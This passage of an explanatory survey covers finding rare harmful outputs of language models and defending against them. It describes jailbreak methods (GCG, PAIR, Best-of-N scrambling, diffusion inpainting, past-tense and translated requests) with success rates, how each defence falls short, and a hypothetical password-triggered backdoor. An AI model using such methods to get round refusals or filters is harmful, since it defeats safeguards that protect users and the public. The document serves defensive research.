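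KL(q‖P) = E_q[log(q/P)],

where the average is over the sampler's own output. It is high when the sampler produces examples that are very unlikely in the posterior, so it measures realism. For both, lower values are better.

Given the museum's green-cheese reply, the posterior probability is 2/3 for the ordinary question about the moon (A), 1/3 for the request to finish the old joke (B) and almost zero for the gibberish (C). The table compares four possible samplers.

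| Sampler | Forward KL (coverage) | Reverse KL (realism) |
|---|---|---|
| A two-thirds of the time, B one-third | 0 | 0 |
| A and B equally often | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| A 60%, B 30%, C 10% | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| Always B | infinite | 1.10 |

Adding some gibberish hardly affects coverage but makes the samples much less realistic. A sampler that always returns B has an infinite forward divergence, because it gives A a probability of zero. Xun and colleagues cap each example's contribution at 50 so that one missing example doesn't determine the whole score. With that cap, this sampler would have a forward score of about 33.

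PosteriorBench (November 2026) is a benchmark of 21 tasks for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba. Each task pairs a user's prompt with a behaviour that a simple text pattern can detect, such as mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character. The behaviours' probabilities range from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. A sampler must produce the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses, so for the rarest behaviours it must raise the probability about ten-thousandfold without otherwise distorting the responses.

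Methods that required no training, such as selecting an instruction from a large set or steering the model's internal activity towards the behaviour, improved little after about 10⁵ runs of the model. Fine-tuning overtook them after about 10⁶ runs. No method was both efficient and faithful to the posterior.

Fine-tuning used three-quarters of its inferences to collect genuine examples of the behaviour. With a million inferences in total and a behaviour that occurs with probability 10⁻⁵, it would find only seven or eight examples.

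One task was to find responses with profanity to a question about the meaning of "get sandbagged". After 3.7 million inferences, the fine-tuned model had a forward divergence of 3.1 and a reverse divergence of 4.3, and its sample response was a plausible definition containing a swear word. The best single instruction scored about 25 on both and led to an outburst unrelated to the question. Steering scored 50.0 and 47.3 and produced near-gibberish. All three samples contained profanity, but only the first resembled what the model would say on its own.

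Xun and colleagues also found that a mixture of up to 16 instructions improved coverage without making the samples less realistic. Letting the original model influence or finish each response improved both coverage and realism.

PosteriorBench samples responses to a fixed prompt and does not test reverse models. A similar test of a reverse model would require a large set of prompts that produce a given output, in proportion to how often users type them. The benchmark does show that approximating a posterior is hard even when the behaviour is easy to recognise and the prompt is known.

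### From prompts to frequencies

A developer may also want to know how often a behaviour will occur. Importance sampling can estimate this from the prompts that a backward search finds. If a sampler generates prompt x with probability q(x), the estimate is the average of

[P(x) / q(x)] × P(y|x)

over its samples. The ratio P(x)/q(x), called the importance weight, corrects for the fact that the sampler generates some prompts more often than users type them.

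In the museum example, the true frequency of the cheese reply is 1.5 in a million. Suppose a sampler returns A and B equally often. Each sample of A contributes (0.01 / 0.5) × 0.0001, or two in a million, and each sample of B contributes (0.000001 / 0.5) × 0.5, or one in a million. The average equals the true frequency. If the sampler matched the posterior exactly, every sample would contribute 1.5 in a million, so one would be enough.

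A sampler that always returns B would give an estimate of 0.5 in a million, however many samples the developer draws. This is a third of the true frequency, because it leaves out A's contribution. In general, prompts that the sampler can never generate make the estimate too low.

Angell and colleagues avoid this when sampling responses to a given prompt by mixing their importance sampler with the original model, so that every possible response has some chance of appearing. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The equivalent for prompts would be to draw some of them from ordinary use. If the museum took 10% of its samples from visitors' questions and the rest from the sampler that always returns B, A would appear once in 1,000 samples.

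The estimate would then be right on average but usually too low. With 100 samples, there is a 90% chance that A never appears, which leaves the estimate at about 0.5 in a million. If A appears once, the estimate rises to about 10.5 in a million, seven times the true figure.

Xun and colleagues estimate that, under mild conditions, a sufficient number of samples is about e^KL(P‖q) divided by the share of samples that show the behaviour. If the forward divergence, KL(P‖q), is 5 and the share is 10%, this is about 1,500 samples. With a divergence of 25 and the same share, it is about 700 billion. In their tests, samplers with fewer samples than this mostly underestimated the behaviour's frequency. The best fine-tuned samplers were off by a factor of about four on average, and the best methods without training by factors of about 20 to 90.

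Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way if the importance weights can be computed. A reverse model gives q(x) directly as a product of token probabilities. A diffusion model gives only a bound on q(x), so inpainted prompts are harder to weight. GCG gives no such probability, but Wu and Hilton adapted its use of gradients to a Metropolis-Hastings sampler that allows weighting.

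If the prior P(x) comes from a language model instead of usage logs, the result is the frequency of the behaviour in text that this model would write, which may differ greatly from its frequency among users.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Developers can also estimate rare risks without finding the prompts responsible. Jones, who was also lead author on the ARCA paper, did this with a different team. They measure the probability that each query in a sample elicits the behaviour, then extrapolate from how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

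They found that −log p, where p is the highest probability expected among n queries, follows a power law in n. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log p by about the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10^(−4.5) among 1,000. Since −log p has fallen by a quarter, the forecast is about 10^(−3.4) for 10,000 queries and 10^(−2.5), or 0.3%, for 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

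Forecasts of misuse of Anthropic's Claude models, extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts were also tested as a way to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap attacker model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of cases, and in 79% of those where the options differed by more than a factor of 100. A similar forecast could help a tester decide whether to continue a forward search.

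Wu and Hilton estimate how often a model's most probable next token will be a particular one when inputs are drawn from a specified distribution, such as random sequences of English words. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and the methods could run the model only 65,536 times. To check the estimates, they ran the model about 4.3 billion times for each distribution.

Some of the methods search for inputs that produce the rare token and apply importance weights. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need to find one. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may lead to the rare token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, so its estimate can be badly wrong if they are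 related.

The search-based methods gave better estimates on average. But Wu and Hilton describe a model on which search would fail because it outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Search is also unreliable in less extreme cases. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that search often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, so their estimated probability is zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know.

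Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can consist of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the target token and makes small changes to copies of them. It was often more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty, because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure may prefer that bias, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed failure.

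Jones and colleagues' approach is closer to practical use than Wu and Hilton's. It works with realistic queries and large models, whereas Wu and Hilton tested networks of one to four layers on single-token outputs and inputs with independent tokens. However, Jones and colleagues' approach assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and they tested it on at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled.

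Extrapolation can also miss a sudden change. If the museum's chatbot talks about green cheese whenever someone mentions Tuesday, but none of the sampled questions does, a smooth trend in their probabilities won't reveal the failure. Conversely, as Jones and colleagues point out, a search that optimises prompts may find failures too rare to occur in use. A developer who uses both extrapolation and search can check whether a prompt found by search belongs to a type that users send.

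### Prompts that backward search misses

Reverse models and inpainting mostly generate fluent text, so they seldom find gibberish triggers. GCG and ARCA can find such triggers because they measure whether each token change makes the output more probable. This method fails when the trigger works only as a whole. If a model misbehaves only after a password of ten random tokens, a guess with nine correct tokens may make the misbehavior no more probable than a guess with none. Neither forward nor backward search is likely to find such a password.

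A backward model can also miss fluent prompts that have little connection with the output in the training data. The Tuesday fault is one example, but forward search can find it with ordinary test questions if enough of them mention Tuesday. Forward methods can also try unusual forms of a request. Best-of-N's scrambled prompts, which a model trained on ordinary text would rarely write, succeeded on 77% of the behaviours for the Circuit Breakers model.

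Backward search requires a target output, so it can't look for a harm that nobody has thought to specify. Forward search with a broad classifier is more likely to find one. Perez and colleagues looked through their chatbot's offensive replies and found several distinct problems, including discriminatory jokes that it had memorised. But a classifier for offensive language would miss a polite reply with dangerous medical advice. ARCA has the same limitation, since the tester has to write a score for the behaviour. Jones, Dragan and colleagues say they leave open the problem of failures that no single prompt, output or score can capture. To find these, people or a general-purpose model may have to read ordinary transcripts without looking for a particular harm.

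Long agent histories are difficult for a different reason. An AI agent's prompt can include hours of its own actions, along with web pages, error messages and command results. A backward search would have to generate all of this, using only actions the target would take and results the computer would return. The experiments described so far used much shorter prompts.

Forward search produces consistent histories automatically, because the target takes its own actions and a real or simulated computer responds. Perez and colleagues generated whole conversations this way and found that offensive replies tended to lead to more offensive replies. For agents, the difficulty is the number of model calls required. If a task takes 50 calls and the failure occurs in one run out of 10,000, a tester needs 500,000 calls on average to see it once.

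## Using the prompts found to train and filter models

After a search finds prompts that produce a harmful output, developers can train the model to respond to them safely, a method called adversarial training. They can also use backward prediction to check a finished chatbot's answers before users see them.

### Why a fixed list leaves gaps

The simplest form of adversarial training uses a fixed list of bad prompts. The developer pairs each prompt with a refusal or a corrected answer and trains the model to give that reply. Suppose the museum's list contains prompt B, the request to finish the old joke about the moon. After training, the chatbot may handle this wording correctly but still give the green-cheese reply when a visitor makes the same request in French.

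In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu and colleagues point to real cases in which models refused a harmful request but answered it when someone put it in the past tense or translated it into a less common language.

Many training methods also search for small changes that make each listed prompt more harmful. This protects the model against variations on those prompts, but not against whole types of prompt missing from the list. Let ℓ(x, y) be the model's loss on prompt x and harmful output y after the worst such change. Training on a list lowers the average of ℓ over the list, but the developer wants a low average over all the prompts that lead to harmful outputs. Hu and colleagues try to close the gap between these two averages.

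### Distributional Adversarial Training

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), starts from harmful outputs and generates new prompts for each one:

1. The researchers took 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, each with an output that begins to comply.
2. The diffusion model LLaDA filled in 1,000 prompts for each output, using the inpainting method of Lüdke and colleagues.
3. The researchers ran these prompts on the target model. For each behaviour, they kept the 16 prompts whose replies a judge model rated most harmful.
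4. During training, an algorithm makes each prompt more dangerous by changing its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model.
5. The training then makes the harmful output less probable and a refusal more probable, while holding the model's ordinary behaviour steady.

Leaving out the weights on the individual terms, the objective to minimise is

L = E[ max_δ ( log P(y|x + δ) − log P(y_ref|x + δ) ) ] + λD.

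E is the average over harmful outputs y and the prompts x that the diffusion model samples for them. δ is the change to the embeddings, and y_ref is the refusal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and trained models' replies to ordinary prompts, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose y is "The moon is made of green cheese" and the museum uses "The moon is made of rock" in place of a refusal. If the worst change to the prompt gives these sentences probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the part of the loss in brackets is log 2, or 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.6, the bracketed part falls to −4.1. It could keep falling without limit as the probability of the cheese sentence approaches zero. Without D, training could therefore ruin the chatbot's ordinary answers to make ever smaller improvements on the bad ones.

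### The bound on the error

Hu and colleagues prove that the method's error depends on how well the diffusion model imitates the true distribution of prompts. Let ε be the total variation distance between the diffusion model's distribution over prompts and the true one, averaged over harmful outputs. If ℓ always lies between −M and M, then

|R_true − R_diffusion| ≤ 2Mε,

where R_true is the average loss over the true prompts and R_diffusion the average over the diffusion model's prompts. To see why, take a single output y. One can turn the diffusion model's distribution into the true one by moving at most a share ε of the probability from some prompts to others, where ε is now the distance for this output. The loss on two prompts differs by at most 2M, so the average changes by at most 2Mε. Averaging over all outputs gives the result.

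With M = 5 and ε = 0.03, the two averages differ by at most 0.3. With ε = 0.5, they could differ by 5, which is half the range of the loss.

The theorem doesn't cover the experiment very well. It applies to prompts taken directly from the diffusion model, but Hu and colleagues kept only 1.6% of them. The total variation distance between a distribution and its top 1.6% is 0.984, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about the prompts they used. The theorem also requires a limit on the loss, but they removed an earlier method's loss thresholds because the model became more robust without them.

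Selecting the prompts still makes practical sense. In the museum example, the selection would keep prompt B, which an attacker would also choose. It would drop prompt A, the ordinary question about the moon, because A hardly ever produces the cheese reply. But A causes most of the cheese replies that visitors see, and this kind of training might not reduce them much.

### Results on Llama and Qwen

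Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 behaviours from a different collection, JailbreakBench. The table shows the share of behaviours that each attack elicited from versions of Llama3-8B. In the "plain request" column, the attacker sent the unaltered request 1,000 times. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) changes embeddings in the same way as DAT but uses a fixed list of prompts.

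| Training | Any attack | Inpainting | Best-of-N | GCG | PAIR | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 98% | 99% | 39% | 30% | 33% |
| CAT | 88% | 88% | 0% | 4% | 13% | 0% |
| LAT | 94% | 94% | 0% | 9% | 15% | 1% |
| Circuit Breakers | 94% | 92% | 56% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| MixAT | 77% | 77% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding changes | 88% | 23% | 88% | 20% | 13% | 4% |
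| DAT | 36% | 32% | 0% | 8% | 8% | 2% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of behaviours after DAT, compared with 75% after MixAT and 93% after CAT.

The diffusion prompts and the embedding changes protect against different attacks. Training on the diffusion prompts alone worked best against inpainting but left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N's scrambled requests, and adding the embedding changes fixed this.

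DAT's lead over MixAT, the next-best method, comes from its results against the inpainting attack. The other four attacks together succeeded on between 8 and 18 of the 100 behaviours after DAT and between 4 and 10 after MixAT, depending on how much their successes overlapped. DAT did improve on the original model's robustness to a variety of unseen attacks, as Lüdke and colleagues write, but CAT achieved about as much without any diffusion prompts.

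### Testing against the training attack

The inpainting test used the same method that had supplied DAT's training prompts, and none of the competing models had trained on inpainted prompts. In the comparison of 36% with 77%, therefore, only DAT had been prepared for the hardest test. The test behaviours came from another collection, so DAT had not simply memorised the answers. But the result is little evidence of how DAT would respond to prompts from a different kind of backward search.

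Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give some evidence in *CHASE* of how much this preparation matters. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests, without showing it any known jailbreaks. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the rewrites that had worked. The average harmfulness score fell by 43.2% on five kinds of attack not used in training. An otherwise identical model trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalise to these five.

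Even the more varied training gave uneven protection. It reduced PAIR's score by only 20% to 28%, and on one of the two test sets the harmfulness score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fairer test of DAT would use prompts from Li and colleagues' investigators, or from a diffusion model that an attacker had trained further.

### The number and quality of prompts

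Hu and colleagues also varied the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour. Inpainting succeeded on 54% of behaviours with one prompt and 22% with 16, whereas the main results give 32% for 16 prompts. The models in this smaller experiment also scored lower for helpfulness, so they may have resisted more attacks simply because they refused more requests.

The choice of prompts mattered even more than the number. When they trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts, inpainting still succeeded on 61% of behaviours, so training on one good prompt worked better than training on 16 bad ones. They conclude that the training prompts must come from the natural distribution of harmful prompts. But the good and bad prompts came from the same diffusion model and differed in how well they worked on the target. Equally effective prompts from a forward search might have done just as well, but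 the experiment didn't test this.

### The cost in helpfulness

A model can resist every attack by refusing everything, so researchers also check whether it still answers harmless requests. XSTest does this with requests that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Llama3-8B's score fell from 0.660 to 0.464 after DAT, which means it complied with about 30% fewer of them. CAT led to the same score, so the diffusion prompts don't seem to have made this model refuse more harmless requests than CAT did. On Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell from 0.748 to 0.544 with CAT and to 0.464 with DAT.

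General knowledge declined less. Llama3-8B's scores on standard tests hardly changed, while Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on a set of difficult school science questions fell from 61.9% to 58.4%.

With training mild enough to keep Llama's helpfulness close to its original level, DAT was only about as robust against inpainting as the older methods, which failed on at least 77% of behaviours in the main test.

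Counting refusals can also miss a drop in the quality of a model's answers. Markasserithodi and colleagues' model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but its score on MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

### Searching over outputs

A different approach suits failures like the one after prompt A, where an ordinary question occasionally gets a bad reply. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, a method that takes the prompts as given and searches for bad outputs.

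In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model generates it. The museum's chatbot gives the cheese reply to prompt A once in 10,000 times, so training would seldom correct it, and would do so even less often as the reply became rarer.

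RePULSe therefore samples from a distribution that favours bad replies:

σ(y|x) ∝ P(y|x) e^(−βr(x, y)),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the preference. Suppose the cheese reply has a reward of −5, every other reply has a reward of 5, and β is 1. The cheese reply's share of the samples rises from 0.01% to about 69%.

Nobody can sample from σ exactly, so Zhao and colleagues train a second language model, the proposal model, to approximate it. Its loss penalises it for missing any kind of bad reply. The main model trains as usual, with an extra term that lowers the probability of the bad replies the proposal model finds. As the main model improves, σ changes, and the proposal model keeps learning to find the remaining failures.

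They first tried this on DistilGPT2, a very small model, with one prompt and two-token replies, so that they could calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then almost stopped. RePULSe reduced it much further, with nearly the same average reward. On models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, it also gave a better balance between average reward and the frequency of bad replies. GCG attacks seemed to succeed less often too, though this test used only ten prompts.

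These gains may depend on how far training has already gone. The proposal model uses half the samples, so the main model gets half as many updates. In settings where the main model still had much to learn, standard methods with the full number of updates did far better.

RePULSe could not find the chatbot's Tuesday fault unless some of the training prompts mentioned Tuesday. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the two approaches are complementary. A search for prompts can find those on which a model fails, and the proposal model can then find more of the bad replies that model might give to them.

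### Inferring the question from a draft answer

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. An attacker can easily get past a filter that checks only the user's prompt by disguising a harmful request, but the answer often reveals the real request. A backward model can read a draft answer and guess a plain question that would lead to it, and the filter can check that question.

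Yerram and colleagues built such a filter from their time-reversed language models (TRLMs). GPT-3.5 first checks the user's prompt. If the prompt passes, the chatbot drafts an answer and the TRLM generates several questions from it. GPT-3.5 checks these questions too, and if it rejects more than a set number, the system blocks the answer.

The test used 11 harmful questions and 72 jailbreak prompts, all of which GPT-3.5 had let through when given only the prompt. It also used 49 easy harmless questions and 48 harmless questions that look suspicious. TRLM-Ba was trained on reversed text, and TRLM-Fo is a forward model instructed to guess the question.

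| Model | Rejections allowed | Missed questions | Missed jailbreaks | False alarms, easy | False alarms, suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRLM-Ba | 2 | 18% | 53% | 8% | 0% |
| TRLM-Ba | 4 | 27% | 65% | 2% | 0% |
| TRLM-Ba | 6 | 27% | 69% | 2% | 0% |
| TRLM-Fo | 2 | 0% | 36% | 2% | 17% |
| TRLM-Fo | 4 | 36% | 56% | 0% | 12% |
| TRLM-Fo | 6 | 45% | 71% | 0% | 6% |

TRLM-Ba balanced missed attacks and false alarms better than TRLM-Fo. With two rejections allowed, it missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms in total than TRLM-Fo did with four.

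TRLM-Ba missed 53% of the 72 jailbreaks, but these were the hardest cases because GPT-3.5 had already caught the other 400 of the original 472. Adding TRLM-Ba would reduce the share that gets past the whole system from 15% to 8%.

The samples are too small to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. Even with no false alarms in 48 questions, the true rate could be as high as 6%. Even a low rate matters when most prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of the others, it blocks about 20 harmless prompts for every harmful one that arrives.

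### The backtranslation defence

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea without a separate harm filter. An ordinary language model guesses the request behind the draft answer, choosing the most harmful one if several are possible. The system gives this guess to the chatbot. If the chatbot refuses it, the system refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise, the user receives the draft.

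A bad guess could make the system refuse a harmless request. If the museum's chatbot explains how a moon rocket burns its fuel, the model might guess that the visitor had asked how to make explosives. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues calculate how well the guessed request x′ explains the draft y:

(1/N) × [log P(y₁|x′) + log P(y₂|x′, y₁) + … ],

where the sum runs over the first N tokens of the draft. If the result is below −2, they discard the guess and return the draft. This limit corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% per token. A request for instructions on explosives would probably fail the check, because it would rarely lead to an account of a moon landing.

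The table shows how often the system withstood attacks on 50 harmful requests. The first figure in each cell is for the chatbot alone and the second is for the chatbot with backtranslation.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 94% → 100% | 66% → 100% | 8% → 98% |
| AutoDAN | 64% → 98% | 40% → 98% | 4% → 96% |
| PAIR against the chatbot alone | 36% → 88% | 64% → 98% | 8% → 94% |
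| PAIR against the whole system | 36% → 76% | 64% → 94% | 8% → 56% |

The last row is the most realistic, since a real attacker can see the system's replies and adapt to them. Wang and colleagues argue that attackers find it harder to manipulate an answer than a prompt. The drop from 94% to 56% on Vicuna suggests that they can still manipulate the answer indirectly, by changing the prompt until the defence infers a less revealing question from the answer. Vicuna also had little safety training, and the defence relies on the chatbot to refuse undisguised harmful requests. All these figures are generous to the defence, because the judge rated replies from 1 to 10 for harmfulness and only a 10 counted as a successful attack.

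The defence made harmless answers slightly worse. Vicuna's quality score fell from 6.80 to 6.34, or to 6.11 without the check on the guessed request. The average time per harmless prompt rose from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the chatbot's second reply after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, reduced this to 50 seconds.

Neither filter would catch the reply that the moon is made of green cheese. The obvious question behind it is what the moon is made of, which no filter should block. Backward filters are useful when a harmful answer points to a harmful request, but they can't detect a false answer to an ordinary question.

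### Dual use and release precautions

Anyone who generates prompts for adversarial training also has a collection of working attacks. Attacking is easier than defending, because an attacker needs only one successful prompt and the developer has to protect against all of them. After DAT, attacks using about a thousand inpainted prompts per behaviour still succeeded for 32% of the behaviours on Llama3-8B. Developers have the advantage of being able to search for failures and train against them before releasing a model.

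Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable proposal model, which is trained to produce the worst replies it can, could do serious harm if someone stole or leaked it. They add that anyone could already build something similar by running ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed.

Lüdke and colleagues defend publishing the inpainting method. They argue that others would probably have discovered it, that it is easy to implement once the idea is known, and that developers can prepare while diffusion language models are still new. They contacted the providers of public AI assistants before releasing their code. They also withheld the prompts they had generated and blacked out the attacks in their printed examples.

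They also urge developers to test diffusion models and similar systems for this ability before release. A developer could have a new model fill in prompts for a set of harmful outputs, run those prompts on several chatbots and count how many succeed. The count would be most useful when compared with counts for models that anyone can already download, such as LLaDA, because withholding a new model that does no better would prevent little harm.

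Lüdke and colleagues suggest that if a model does well on the test, its developer should suppress its prompt-filling ability or release only an instruction-tuned version. Since modest fine-tuning can restore the ability, the developer should also test the model after such fine-tuning. Suppressing the ability would hinder defenders too, since outside researchers need it to generate training prompts for DAT. A developer could reduce this problem by giving the base model only to vetted safety researchers.
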